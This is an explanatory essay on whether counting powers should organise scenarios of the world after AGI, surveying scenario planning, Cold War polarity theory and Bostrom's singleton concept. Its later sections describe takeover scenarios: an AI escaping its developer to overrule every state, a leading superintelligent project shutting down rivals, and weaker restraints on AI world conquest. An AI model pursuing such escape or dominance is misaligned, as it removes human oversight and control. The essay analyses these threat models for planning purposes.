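# Is the number of powers the right main axis for scenarios of the world after AGI?

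## What a scenario scheme is and what its main axis has to do

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Governments, researchers and think tanks have written many descriptions of what the world might look like once AGI exists, and they need a way to organize them. A scenario scheme is a set of possible futures sorted by one or more stated variables. Its main axis is the variable that divides the futures first, and any other variables subdivide the resulting groups.

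Many schemes for the world after AGI first divide scenarios by the number of powers, that is, by whether one actor dominates all the others or several have to reckon with each other. Some writers would start instead with whose values prevail, who controls and shares the gains from AI, or whether people in general keep any influence. The choice of main axis affects which futures readers group together, and therefore which dangers they prepare for.

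### Why planners write scenarios

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British Government Office for Science's handbook for officials on long-range planning, says forecasting models are limited because they extend past trends and assume that the whole system will keep working the same way. Users can change the assumed growth rate, but they cannot easily ask what happens if the system itself changes, as it probably will over a few decades. Scenario planners start from that possibility and describe several futures without claiming that any one will come true.

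Pierre Wack, who ran a planning group at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. The world usually changes little from one year to the next, so managers learn to trust the forecast, and then it fails at the turning point, when they need it most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts put American growth for 1982 at 2.1%, but output fell by 1.8%. The company had by then been using scenarios for a decade, and the Harvard Business Review credited them with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for when it would come. That account comes largely from the people who ran the scenario work. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* traces formal scenarios to the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, where researchers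 described states of the world so that they could compare weapons systems and military strategies against them.

AI is an obvious candidate for scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is based on a distinction between risk, where planners can work out probabilities, and deep uncertainty, where they do not even know the range of outcomes and more data will not settle the matter. The report therefore gives no likelihoods for its five futures.

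According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), sceptics of detailed AI scenarios object that a story made of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. For example, ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance will all come true only about 11% of the time. Defenders reply that a detailed story at least forces critics to name the step they do not believe.

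### How to make a two-axis matrix

According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), consultants had by the 2000s adopted a grid with two axes and four cells as their default technique. The review traces the grid to Wack at Shell and to a later consultancy, the Global Business Network.

In GO-Science's method, a group lists everything that might drive change in its field and places each driver on a chart by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. The drivers that are both important and uncertain are the "critical uncertainties", and the group should have ten or more of them. It rewrites each as a line between two opposite outcomes, for example from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating growth. It then sorts the lines into two clusters that do not depend on each other and draws one axis from each cluster. The two axes cross to form four cells,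 each a possible future. The group describes daily life in every cell (work, schools, politics, the climate) and names each future, taking care not to give a pleasant name only to the one it prefers.

GO-Science used this method to study how British society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its carbon emissions. One axis ran from low to high growth and technical progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four scenarios were the Slow Lane, Self-Preservation, Metropolitan and Atomised Societies.

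The instruction about independence matters because two axes that always move together give no more information than one. If high growth always brought high trust, and low growth low trust, two of the four cells would describe worlds that cannot happen.

The 2007 review credits Wack with the technique, but he was less impressed by simple crossing than its later users were. An early experiment at Shell's French company combined two questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open up its oil market or leave it as it was. Wack said the four scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. The useful stage came next, when the planners studied how the forces acted on each other and found that some outcomes were already settled and others impossible. Practitioners also disagree about what the grid is. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario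 method* contrasts two readings of it, both current within a single school of scenario planning.

### What the first question shows and what it buries

The council of an imaginary fishing town wants to know what the harbour will be like in thirty years, so its planners write eight futures. A single company owns every boat in four of them, and the boats belong to dozens of families in the other four. The company has some reason to leave enough fish to breed, so fish are plentiful in three of its four futures. The families compete for the catch, and fish are plentiful in only one of theirs.

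Suppose the planners ask first about ownership. The council then sees a one-owner group and a many-owner group, and the one-owner group puts three busy harbours and one empty one under a single label. If the planners ask first about fish, the empty company harbour joins the three that the families emptied. This grouping hides the difference in ownership, which matters to a deckhand who wants to know whether there will be a second employer to go to. Neither ordering shows whether the profits stay in the town.

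Ownership is still worth asking about. If all eight futures are equally likely, the chance of plentiful fish is one in two before the council asks, and three in four once it learns that there is one owner. But a council deciding whether to build a cannery should not treat one owner as a guarantee, because there is still a one in four chance that fish won't be plentiful.

The same thing happens in published schemes. GO-Science sorts its AI futures first by whether progress in capability slows, continues or takes off. The "slows" group contains two very different futures, which its heading does not distinguish. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm that AI does. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the leading edge, and criminals and hostile states widely use what they produce.

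### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A power, or pole, is an actor at the top level that no other actor can simply overrule. Today the word suggests a large state, but an alliance, a company or an AI system could also be one.

Polarity is the number of such powers. A world with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar, though people who write about AI often call any world with more than one power multipolar. The term comes from international relations. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* finds wide agreement that polarity has to do with the number of great powers, but hardly any beyond that on what the concept means or how to measure it.

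A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, added that the agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. This definition is stricter than the usual sense of "unipolar", which an essay from the Hoover Institution describes as one superpower with nearly matchless military superiority. Other states can survive beside a superpower and sometimes defy it.

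The concept of a singleton is otherwise very loose. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly machine that nobody could thwart would all be singletons. Bostrom even allowed that a moral code could be one, if it enforced itself so well that the whole world acted in concert. A singleton may also contain many different people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does. So we can know that a world is a singleton, with one agency at the top, without knowing what life is like under it.

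Aligned AI is AI that does what its developers or users intend. It need not benefit humanity, since an AI that serves a tyrant is aligned in this sense. Human influence is the ability of humans in general, not just a few, to steer economies, states and culture. A world can have perfectly aligned AI and very little human influence, for example if one family controls all the AI.

### Systems, developers and powers

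Writers on AI often treat the number of AI systems, the number of organisations that develop them, and the number of powers at the top as the same thing. For example, Raemon and Dakara's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines a multipolar scenario as one where "no single AI or agent takes over the world". That definition covers both a world of rival states and a world of rival machines. The three numbers can vary independently, as a few invented worlds show.

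| Invented world | AI systems | Developers | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company supplies its AI to five rival states, none of which can overrule another | Millions of copies | One | Five |
| Twenty companies compete inside a country whose government dominates the world | Many | Twenty | One |
| One AI system has escaped its only developer and overrules every state | One | One | One |

The first row holds only while the states can keep the company in check. If the company could switch off their AI at will and no state could stop it, it would itself be a power, and perhaps the only one.

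The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has written an ending much like that. CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) presents five scenarios along two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The second variable counts developers, though it resembles polarity. Developers begin to turn into powers only in the ending called "Silicon blackmail", where a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. CFG's more detailed method has separate variables for companies and countries. One is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and another is whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one.

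### Five tests for a main axis

CFG's planners began with 25 candidate variables and kept nine. Their reasons for keeping or dropping each one are a useful model. Five tests, some close to CFG's own, help decide whether a variable should be the main axis.

The variable must be definable and observable, so that two observers of the same world would agree on its value. "At least one year ahead" roughly meets this standard. The broad axes on CFG's summary chart do worse. CFG concedes that they are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

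Knowing the answer should also make it much easier to predict the outcomes we care about, whether those are war, poverty, freedom or survival. In the fishing town, knowing who the owner was shifted the odds from even to three in four. If fish had been equally common under the families and the company, the question of ownership would not have helped, however easy it was to answer.

Third, the variable must come early enough in the chain of causes to be useful, since nobody can plan with a variable that only restates whether the future goes well. CFG looked for variables in the middle of the chain. It set aside public backlash against AI as too far upstream, because it acts mainly through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. It also set aside decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others, as too far downstream, because superintelligence would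 probably bring it about. If that is right, the number of powers may itself result from how AI develops, which would make it a poor place to begin. But CFG gives this point only one line, so it is more a judgement than a finding.

The main axis also needs a variable whose value lasts, because one that keeps changing describes moments within a future and cannot sort whole futures from each other. GO-Science recommends that scenarios look at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty or more. A developer's one-year lead could disappear several times in such a period, but Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever.

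Finally, the variable must not restate another one. If we define a singleton as an agency that nobody can resist, the finding that resistance fails in every singleton only repeats the definition. Milder cases are common. GO-Science, for example, first used a single variable for both the adoption of AI and the loss of jobs to it, then separated the two after comments from reviewers.

The tests conflict, because variables late in the causal chain tend to be the most informative about outcomes but the hardest to change. People who want different things from a scheme may therefore reasonably weigh the tests differently. An intelligence analyst watching for early warnings needs a variable that shows up in the evidence. A legislator needs one that a law can still affect, while a philosopher who thinks in centuries may accept a vague definition if the thing defined would last. GO-Science tells its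 users to pick the uncertainties that matter most to their stakeholders and their field of policy, and these would differ between a defence ministry and a trade union.

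## The Cold War debate over how many great powers make a stable world

Scholars of international relations were classifying worlds by the number of great powers decades before anyone did the same for AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than all other states, each had a bloc of weaker allies, and both had hydrogen bombs. Scholars wanted to know whether such a world was more likely to end in a great war than the older Europe of five or six roughly equal powers.

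### Kaplan's six systems

In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan described six possible international systems, some of which had never existed. The economist Kenneth Boulding reviewed the book in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958) and noticed that Kaplan's list resembled economists' list of market types, which runs from many competing firms to a single monopolist.

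| Kaplan's system | Who holds power | Boulding's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | A small group of states, typically six or seven, of roughly equal strength | Competition between firms |
| Loose bipolar | Two much larger states with loose blocs around them, and some neutrals | Oligopoly (a few large firms) |
| Tight bipolar | Two blocs and no neutrals | Duopoly (two firms) |
| Universal international | A world body strong enough to prevent war, with nations still jockeying beneath it | Cartel |
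| Hierarchical international | One world nation that has absorbed nearly all the others | Monopoly |
| Unit veto | Any state, however small, can destroy any other before it is itself destroyed | Almost none |

The list distinguishes systems by more than the number of powers. Both bipolar systems have two leading powers, but they differ in whether anyone can stay neutral. The unit veto system is defined by a weapon, so it could have any number of members. Boulding thought the nearest thing to it was the Wild West, where the Colt revolver made a small man as dangerous as a large one.

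Kaplan also gave his balance-of-power system "essential rules". For example, a state should stop fighting rather than eliminate another essential member. Boulding complained that Kaplan did not explain how states come to accept such rules, or how a state becomes essential in the first place. (Eighteenth-century Poland evidently did not qualify, since its neighbours divided it up.)

His larger complaint was that Kaplan had no account of what determines the size of nations. In economics, if firms work best when they are small relative to the market, there will be many of them, and if size brings advantages, a few will absorb the rest. Boulding argued that the same holds for states. In his view, large states suffer mainly from breakdowns in communication, so better communication allows states to grow and reduces their number. He suspected that technology had already advanced so far that only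 a world state was viable. That was premature, as the number of states has grown a great deal since 1958. But if he was right about the mechanism, the number of powers is a result of technology and organization, and a planner who starts by counting powers leaves out these earlier causes.

### Why several powers might be safer

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, set out to explain a belief already common among diplomatic historians, that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. They called a system stable if it would probably keep its essential characteristics, with no single nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. A system that one state came to dominate would therefore have proved unstable, even if the takeover and its aftermath were peaceful.

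They proposed two mechanisms. One is the cross-cutting tie. When there are only two sides, every quarrel sets the same states against each other, and each side comes to see the other as *the* enemy. When there are several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, so both have a reason to limit their hostility. The political scientist Frank Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but stayed closer than they otherwise would have because both were hostile to Israel. He adds that outsiders can exploit such ties. Militant Arab governments disliked communism, but the Soviet Union won friends among them by arming them against Israel.

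The other mechanism is divided attention. If each of N states divides its attention evenly among the others, each rival gets 1/(N − 1) of it, and there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might quarrel. With two states, there is one pair, and each state gives the other all its attention. With eight, there are 28 pairs, but each state gives each rival only a seventh of its attention. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of attention before it drifts towards armed conflict. If that minimum were a fifth, for example, none of the 28 pairs would reach it. Arms races should also slow down, because they depend on each side watching closely what the other buys.

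The argument's weak point is its assumption of an even spread. A state with seven possible rivals can still focus on one of them, as France and Germany focused on each other for decades before 1914. Deutsch and Singer also noted that their argument left out any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, a large omission in 1964.

They did not expect a world of several powers to last. In their model, even a multipolar system whose members follow the balance-of-power rules destroys itself in the long run. In their notes they cite Italy, where the number of city-states fell from seventy or eighty to ten between 1300 and 1527. But they thought tight bipolar systems were substantially less stable in both the short and the long run. They therefore suggested only that, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, a shift towards several powers in the 1960s might give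 humanity some time to find a more dependable basis for world order.

### Why two might be safer

Kenneth Waltz gave the opposite answer in a 1964 article, and his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) built it into the theory that put polarity at the centre of the field. He began from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Each state must therefore provide for its own security, and the steps it takes, such as building up an army, tend to alarm its neighbours. Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive and otherwise ignored the differences between them, much as an economist studying a market ignores the differences between firms. In his theory, international systems differ from one another in their number of great powers.

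Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), compares 1914 with 1956 to explain the advantages of having two great powers. The two alliances that went to war in 1914 were made up of roughly equal partners who needed one another for their security. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia was tied to France in the same way. Any member could drag its partners into a war, and none could hold the others back. In 1956 Britain and France presented the United States with a similar fait accompli when they moved to seize the Suez Canal. The United States opposed them and put one of them under heavy financial pressure. It was able to do this because they depended on American protection far more than the United States depended on them.

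The next advantage of having only two powers is that it is clearer who threatens whom and who should respond, which is often uncertain among several powers. Neville Chamberlain could tell the British in 1938 that Czechoslovakia was a faraway country of which they knew nothing, but Harry Truman could not say that about Korea in 1950, because any gain for the Soviet side looked like a loss for the American side. Great powers also tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and very large states do proportionately less of their business abroad. The American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other, which removed one source of disputes.

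Waltz admitted that two powers that watch each other closely will overreact. He thought this was better than the miscalculations of a multipolar world, where an aggressor can hope that its opponents will fail to unite. He believed German leaders had hoped for this before both world wars. Overreaction, he wrote, leads at worst to some unnecessary weapons and perhaps a few limited wars. But a system can be stable for the powers at the top while people elsewhere die in large numbers, as they did in Korea and Vietnam.

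Both sides agreed that a state with more rivals pays less attention to each. Deutsch and Singer expected this to reduce hostility, while Waltz expected it to produce blunders. Wayman calls this a real disagreement that only evidence could settle.

The Cold War was Waltz's main evidence, but nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as bipolarity, so their effects are hard to separate. In his 1964 argument the two worked together, since each superpower's ability to retaliate helped deter the other. In 1988 Waltz conceded that it was hard to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace, and called nuclear weapons the "other great force for peace". He put the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states close to zero. If he was right, the number of powers can make very little difference to the risk of such a war once they all have nuclear weapons.

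### Unipolar peace

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left a single superpower, a case the original debate had mostly ignored. William Wohlforth, an American scholar of international relations, became the best-known defender of the view that such a world is peaceful. In one version of his argument, summarized in *Sell Unipolarity?* (Legro, 2011), states care about status as well as safety, and they compete for it most fiercely when the ranking is in doubt. If one state is far ahead of the rest, the ranking is clear and states have less to fight about. Wohlforth used this to explain why the great powers had not fought each other since 1991.

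Legro, a political scientist, objected that the great powers had not fought each other in the decades before 1991 either. Competition for status should have changed when two superpowers became one, yet there were still no great-power wars, so something else may explain the peace, such as nuclear deterrence or a change in what states think acceptable. He added that status depends partly on culture, and that in ancient China, for example, it did not follow from power alone.

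Other predictions about a world with one power also held up poorly. Waltz and others thought the leading state would be tempted to expand too far, and weaker states would arm and ally against it. According to Legro, the United States expanded only modestly given the size of its advantage, and other states did little to openly balance against it.

### How scholars count great powers

Most statistical work on the question relies on the Correlates of War Project, which compiles data on wars, alliances and national capabilities since 1816. Its list of major powers begins with Austria-Hungary, England, France, Prussia and Russia. Italy, Japan, the United States and China join later, others drop out, and the total varies between four and eight. Bipolarity in this data therefore always means that two of several major powers are far stronger than the rest.

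Researchers need a measure of power to decide which states are far stronger than others. Most use material capabilities, such as economic output and military spending, although critics object that these are only tools, and that power is the ability to change what others do. Wayman describes a survey of students and citizens in Canada and Latin America in which both output and military spending predicted well how powerful people thought a country was. Waltz included a state's political competence among its capabilities. Legro warns that this is nearly circular, because a state that gets its way will look competent, and its competence will then seem to explain its success.

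Two common summary numbers are the top two powers' share of all major-power capabilities and an index of inequality. The index is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the largest value it could take with that number of powers, so it is 0 if all are equal and 1 if a single power has everything. The index can differ between worlds where the top two have the same share. If four powers hold 40, 40, 10 and 10% of capabilities, the top two have 80% and the index is about 0.35. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the top two still have 80%, but the index is 0.6 and most people would call the world unipolar. In the real data, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.90.

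Experts disagree on the count even for the same year. In 1993 Waltz denied that the world had become unipolar, because Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist Randall Schweller counts three poles on the eve of the Second World War (the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany), while others see a multipolar system of many powers. The count may also depend on the subject. Legro cites Michael Mastanduno's argument that in economic matters the world was more unipolar during the Cold War than after it, because America's allies then depended on its protection and had to defer to it on trade and money.

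Ancient Greece shows how much a system's classification depends on the definition of polarity. There were two leading cities at the start of the Peloponnesian War, Athens and Sparta, but Wayman classes the system as multipolar because neither could defend itself without allies. He also calls a system unipolar if none of its members are hostile enough to fear each other, so a group of friendly equals would qualify. Wohlforth uses the word in nearly the opposite sense.

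### What the wars of 1815 to 1965 showed

Wayman's main contribution was to notice that people had used "bipolar" in two senses. It can mean that two states hold most of the power, or that states have sorted themselves into two hostile camps. Either condition can hold without the other, and Europe passed through all four combinations in about fifty years.

| | Alliances spread out | Alliances in two camps |
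|---|---|---|
| **Power spread over several states** | Between the First World War and the rise of Hitler | Second World War |
| **Power concentrated in two states** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

He expected a concentration of power in two states and a division of states into two camps to have opposite effects. Waltz argued that when two states hold most of the power, they do not need their allies and can restrain them, so wars should stay small. Deutsch and Singer thought there should be more war when states form two camps, because there are no neutrals to mediate and no ties that cut across the camps. Both arguments could be right, since one is about the distribution of power and the other is about alliances.

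To test this, Wayman measured the major-power system every five years from 1815 to 1965, moving three of the dates slightly because of the world wars. He measured the concentration of power with the two numbers described above. To measure alliances, he counted any group of major powers that all had defence pacts with one another as one pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. If three of six powers formed a bloc, there would be four poles out of a possible six, or 0.67. He compared each measurement with the amount of war in the following five years, counted in nation-months (one country at war for one month).

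The concentration of power in a given year was almost unrelated to whether there were two camps. The alliance measure had a correlation of 0.01 with the share of the top two powers and 0.12 with the index of inequality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier writers who had sorted whole periods of history into "bipolar" and "multipolar" were therefore mixing two separate kinds of polarity.

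Wayman then called a period bipolar in power if the top two states had more than half of all major-power capabilities. By this standard, power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars between states that involved major powers began in those years. That is slightly fewer than expected by chance, but not significantly so in statistical terms. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began under bipolarity. Because he only sorted wars into large and small, the enormous casualties of the world wars do not drive this result.

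This fits Waltz's account of how allies drag each other into war, but it supports only half of the usual claim that bipolarity is stable. Wars were smaller when two powers dominated, though not less frequent. Wayman also found that the relationship weakened when he moved the cut-offs. The 50% line is easier to cross when there are few major powers, since the top two of four always hold at least half of the total.

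When alliances moved away from two camps in the twentieth century, periods with less war tended to follow (a correlation of −0.48), but in the nineteenth century, periods with more war tended to follow (0.31). Wayman suggested that rising hostility may have led nineteenth-century states to leave their blocs to court new allies, and that the same hostility then led to war, but he had no data on hostility to check this. War also changes alliances, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. None of Wayman's correlations explained even half of the variation in the amount of war.

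### Later tests

Other researchers got different results from the same history. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters of allies among all states, not only the major powers, and found that more war followed when there were more poles. Wayman thought this method gave absurd weight to minor states. It counted Finland and Mongolia as a cluster of their own in 1960, which raised the number of possible interactions between clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. The 1950s were the most bipolar decade for alliances since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure, but among the four most multipolar by Bueno de Mesquita's.

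When Wayman compared his own measure with eight published ones, he found that some of them were negatively correlated with each other. A variable on which observers disagree this much would make a poor main axis. Measures of concentrated power are more consistent with each other than measures of alliances are.

In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991), the political scientist Ted Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559 to avoid the complication of nuclear weapons. He judged the system multipolar until 1521 and bipolar afterwards, when the Habsburg and Ottoman empires outweighed everyone else. The change made little difference to the amount of war. Hopf thought this depended more on whether military technology and strategy favoured attack or defence, which had changed much less. His case has other problems, since a sixteenth-century empire was a loose collection of territories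 that could barely pay its soldiers.

By 2007 the political scientist Joseph Grieco had reviewed the evidence and found no solid grounds for thinking that polarity systematically affects the likelihood of war. Later statistical work covering 1816 to 2007 suggests that the world is more peaceful when power is concentrated and the major powers also coordinate their policies. Neither conclusion refutes Wayman's finding about the size of wars, but together they leave little support for the claim that we can judge how likely war is from the number of powers alone.

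### Legro's case against putting polarity first

Legro went further than the statisticians and asked whether analysis should start from polarity at all. He was writing the final chapter of a book whose editors held that unipolarity profoundly affects world politics, and he used the other contributors' evidence to argue against that view.

Legro argued that the effects of polarity are ambiguous because they depend so heavily on other things. Robert Jervis had written that in a unipolar world the leading state and those it protects have much less to fear. Legro replied that this assumes a leading state like the United States. A unipolar world led by Nazi Germany would have the same number of powers but would be terrifying. A real example is the Cold War, when Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, because it feared Soviet intentions more than American strength.

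Polarity also depends partly on what states choose. After the First World War the United States was the most powerful country, but it cut its military spending, brought its troops home and declined to lead. After 1945, when it made about half of the world's output and was the only nuclear power, it built alliances and institutions. Germany's deliberate and rapid rearmament in the 1930s did much to make it a pole. Legro compares the usual theory to an electronic fence that trains a dog, and says that here the dog was controlling the fence. If so, an analyst who explains states' behaviour by the number of poles may be mistaking an effect for a cause.

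His last objection is that counting powers leaves out the ideas and rules that states live by. Two unipolar worlds may differ in whether states respect borders, trade freely or accept the leader's authority. The leading power cannot simply impose such rules, because coercing states that disagree is much harder than leading states that agree.

In polarity's defence, Jervis granted that structure does not determine what states do, but maintained that analysis should still start with it. Waltz had always said that his theory explained why wars keep recurring, not why any particular war broke out, so a list of individual decisions does not refute it. After the Cold War, Waltz (2000) still argued that the changes in polarity and weapons were big but had not transformed the system, and that uncertainty about who is stronger multiplies as the number of powers grows. Material power also limits what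 ideas can achieve. Wohlforth pointed out that Mikhail Gorbachev's plan for a world based on mutual security failed to catch on because the Soviet Union had no wealth to put behind it.

The best defence, which Legro mentions, is that the intentions of the United States may have mattered so much after 1991 because it was the only superpower. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that leading powers are equally likely to be benign or aggressive, and that the chance of a peaceful century is as follows.

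| | Benign leading powers | Aggressive leading powers |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 90% | 10% |
| Several powers | 60% | 40% |

The number of powers matters in this example because it determines how much the outcome depends on character. But each row averages 50%, so a researcher who compared only unipolar with multipolar worlds would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the number is irrelevant. Someone allowed only one question about this world should still ask about character, because the answer moves the odds to 75% or 25%, while knowing the number of powers leaves them at 50%. Nobody knows the real figures, and different ones could make the number of powers the better question.

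Legro himself reached a similar conclusion. He wanted scholars to keep polarity as one variable among others and to study how it combines with them, especially with ideas. He rejected starting with polarity and then using other variables to explain whatever it leaves unexplained, since this works only if each cause has an independent effect that can be added to the rest.

### What a few cases can show

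Kaplan (1961) anticipated much of this trouble in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, where he compared his own field with economics. An economist studying competition can look at many markets at once, and if one becomes a monopoly, there are others to study. A student of international politics has a single system and can compare it only with itself at other times, when weapons, governments and beliefs were different too. Power also has no unit of measurement like money. Kaplan warned that with so many things varying together, a theorist could make almost any explanation fit the facts. He and two colleagues hoped to get around this with a game in which people played rival states, so that they could change the number of players and hold the rest constant, but he did not consider it a substitute for history.

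The samples are small. Even Wayman's 150 years of data contain only about thirty observations, one every five years, with fewer than twenty from either century. Consecutive observations also tend to be similar, because alliances often last longer than five years. There is only one case each of a world with two nuclear superpowers and a world with a single superpower.

A few cases can still be useful. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim that something always happens, and the outbreak of war in 1914 refutes the idea that a world of several great powers will always keep its quarrels small. A single case can also show a mechanism at work. The records of the Suez crisis, for example, show the United States restraining its allies in the way that Waltz described. But we can't learn from a few cases how often a type of world ends well, or separate the effects of causes that arrived together,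 as bipolarity and nuclear weapons did in the 1940s.

The closest thing to an experiment was in 1991, when the number of superpowers fell from two to one but the nuclear arsenals remained. The great powers did not fight each other before the change or in the two decades after it. This is some evidence that the arsenals, or something else that stayed the same, mattered more than the number of superpowers. But the peace after 1991 may also have depended on the remaining superpower being the United States, and there is no comparable case with a different one.

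## How the number of powers became the main axis of AI scenarios

Writers on AI had their own reasons for dividing futures by the number of powers, and preventing war was only one of them. The division goes back to the singleton, a word that Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He first applied it to world orders in some informal remarks in 2002, which he wrote up in 2005 as *What is a Singleton?*

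### What all singletons have in common

Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly machine alike because, he argued, every singleton, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems. In these situations everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would be worse off. Two states in an arms race, for example, might both prefer to spend the money on hospitals, but each has to match what the other buys. A single agency above them could end the race by forbidding it.

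Bostrom's list of such problems also included a race to colonize space that burns up the resources there, and evolutionary competition that ends in a world nobody would have chosen. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicted that the first would happen without a singleton. Bostrom thought a species able to solve these problems might develop very differently in the long run from one that could not, and that this made the concept of a singleton useful even though singletons had little else in common. He also thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, since human societies had already grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. If he was right, it is natural to begin a description of the distant future by asking whether a singleton exists yet.

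But a ruler who can solve a problem may not want to, and Bostrom granted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. His claim is also partly true by definition, because a power without rivals has nobody to race against. By 2014 he had made it entirely true by definition, because he defined a singleton by its ability to solve all major coordination problems. We still have to find out which institutions or machines would have that ability, and what they would use it for.

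### One superintelligent power or many?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked whether there would be one superintelligent power (a singleton) or many. His answer depended mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none getting an overwhelming lead. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome could happen.

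To judge how large a lead might be, he looked at six technologies that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union, including the atom bomb, the satellite and the long-range missile. The slower superpower took between one month and five years to catch up.

A modest lead can also grow. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months, with slow progress for the first nine and explosive progress for the last three, once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If one project starts six months before its nearest rival, the rival will still be three months away from explosive progress when the leader finishes. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to shut down its competitors.

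The leader would still have to decide to do that. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thought it might have been able to create a singleton. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among the intellectuals who favoured threatening or launching a nuclear strike. The American government instead offered the Baruch plan in 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the penalties for cheating. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

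Bostrom listed several things that hold human organizations back from world conquest. States rarely gamble everything for a chance of more. Leaders cannot foresee how a seizure of power will turn out, and conspirators must worry that a smaller group among them will later turn on the rest. In the 1940s, conquest would also have taken an appalling toll in lives and money. He argued that these restraints might be much weaker for a superintelligent AI, which could be a single agent with no internal factions and might foresee the outcome more clearly. A power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would therefore be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was in the 1940s.

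The book then treats the two outcomes with different methods. After a singleton forms, Bostrom wrote, what happens depends almost entirely on its values, so an analyst can do little except work out what those are likely to be. If there are several superintelligent powers, their interactions limit what can happen, and the analyst can use economics, game theory and the theory of evolution. This difference is a good reason to put the two outcomes in separate chapters, but a weaker reason to think that the futures within each chapter resemble one another, especially as the singleton futures range from very good to very bad.

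Bostrom also asked how many people's wishes would govern the winning project. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but they answered to a government elected by voters who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. A lone hacker who built the first superintelligence might answer to nobody. Bostrom's division of scenarios by number of powers doesn't capture this difference, because either project could end in a singleton.

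### Borrowed history and shared words

Bostrom drew heavily on the history of the Cold War, but there is little sign that he drew on its theories of polarity. His notes on whether one project will pull ahead cite histories of the bomb and studies of patent races, but not Kaplan, Waltz, or Deutsch and Singer. The closest source is an article by Vally Koubi and David Lalman on the distribution of power and military research, which he lists with other work on technology races. The short reference list in his 2005 note includes no polarity theorists either. When he discusses what might make political units larger, he says the relevant political science and economics could fill a volume of their own, and does not go into them.

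He uses the words "unipolar" and "multipolar" without citing a source, and both had been in general use for decades. This evidence suggests that he shared a vocabulary with the Cold War scholars and reused some of their best-known cases, but did not build on their arguments.

He did, however, offer an explanation of what determines the number of powers, which Boulding had found missing in Kaplan. Like Boulding, he drew on economists' work on the limits of firms. Large organizations suffer from bureaucracy, leaks, and staff with their own aims, but an AI's parts could be perfectly loyal. An organization run by AI might therefore grow well past the size at which a human one becomes unmanageable.

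### Two meanings of "unipolar"

The world after 1991 was unipolar in the older sense used in international relations, although well over a hundred other independent states could still refuse what the United States asked. Bostrom uses "unipolar" for a world with a singleton, where nobody is left who could refuse.

This is a difference in kind. Waltz's theory starts from anarchy among states, so it would no longer apply if a singleton ended that anarchy. He and his opponents spent decades comparing worlds with two great powers to worlds with five, but both count as multipolar in AI writing. Kaplan's list is closer to Bostrom's division, because it includes a hierarchical system with a single world nation.

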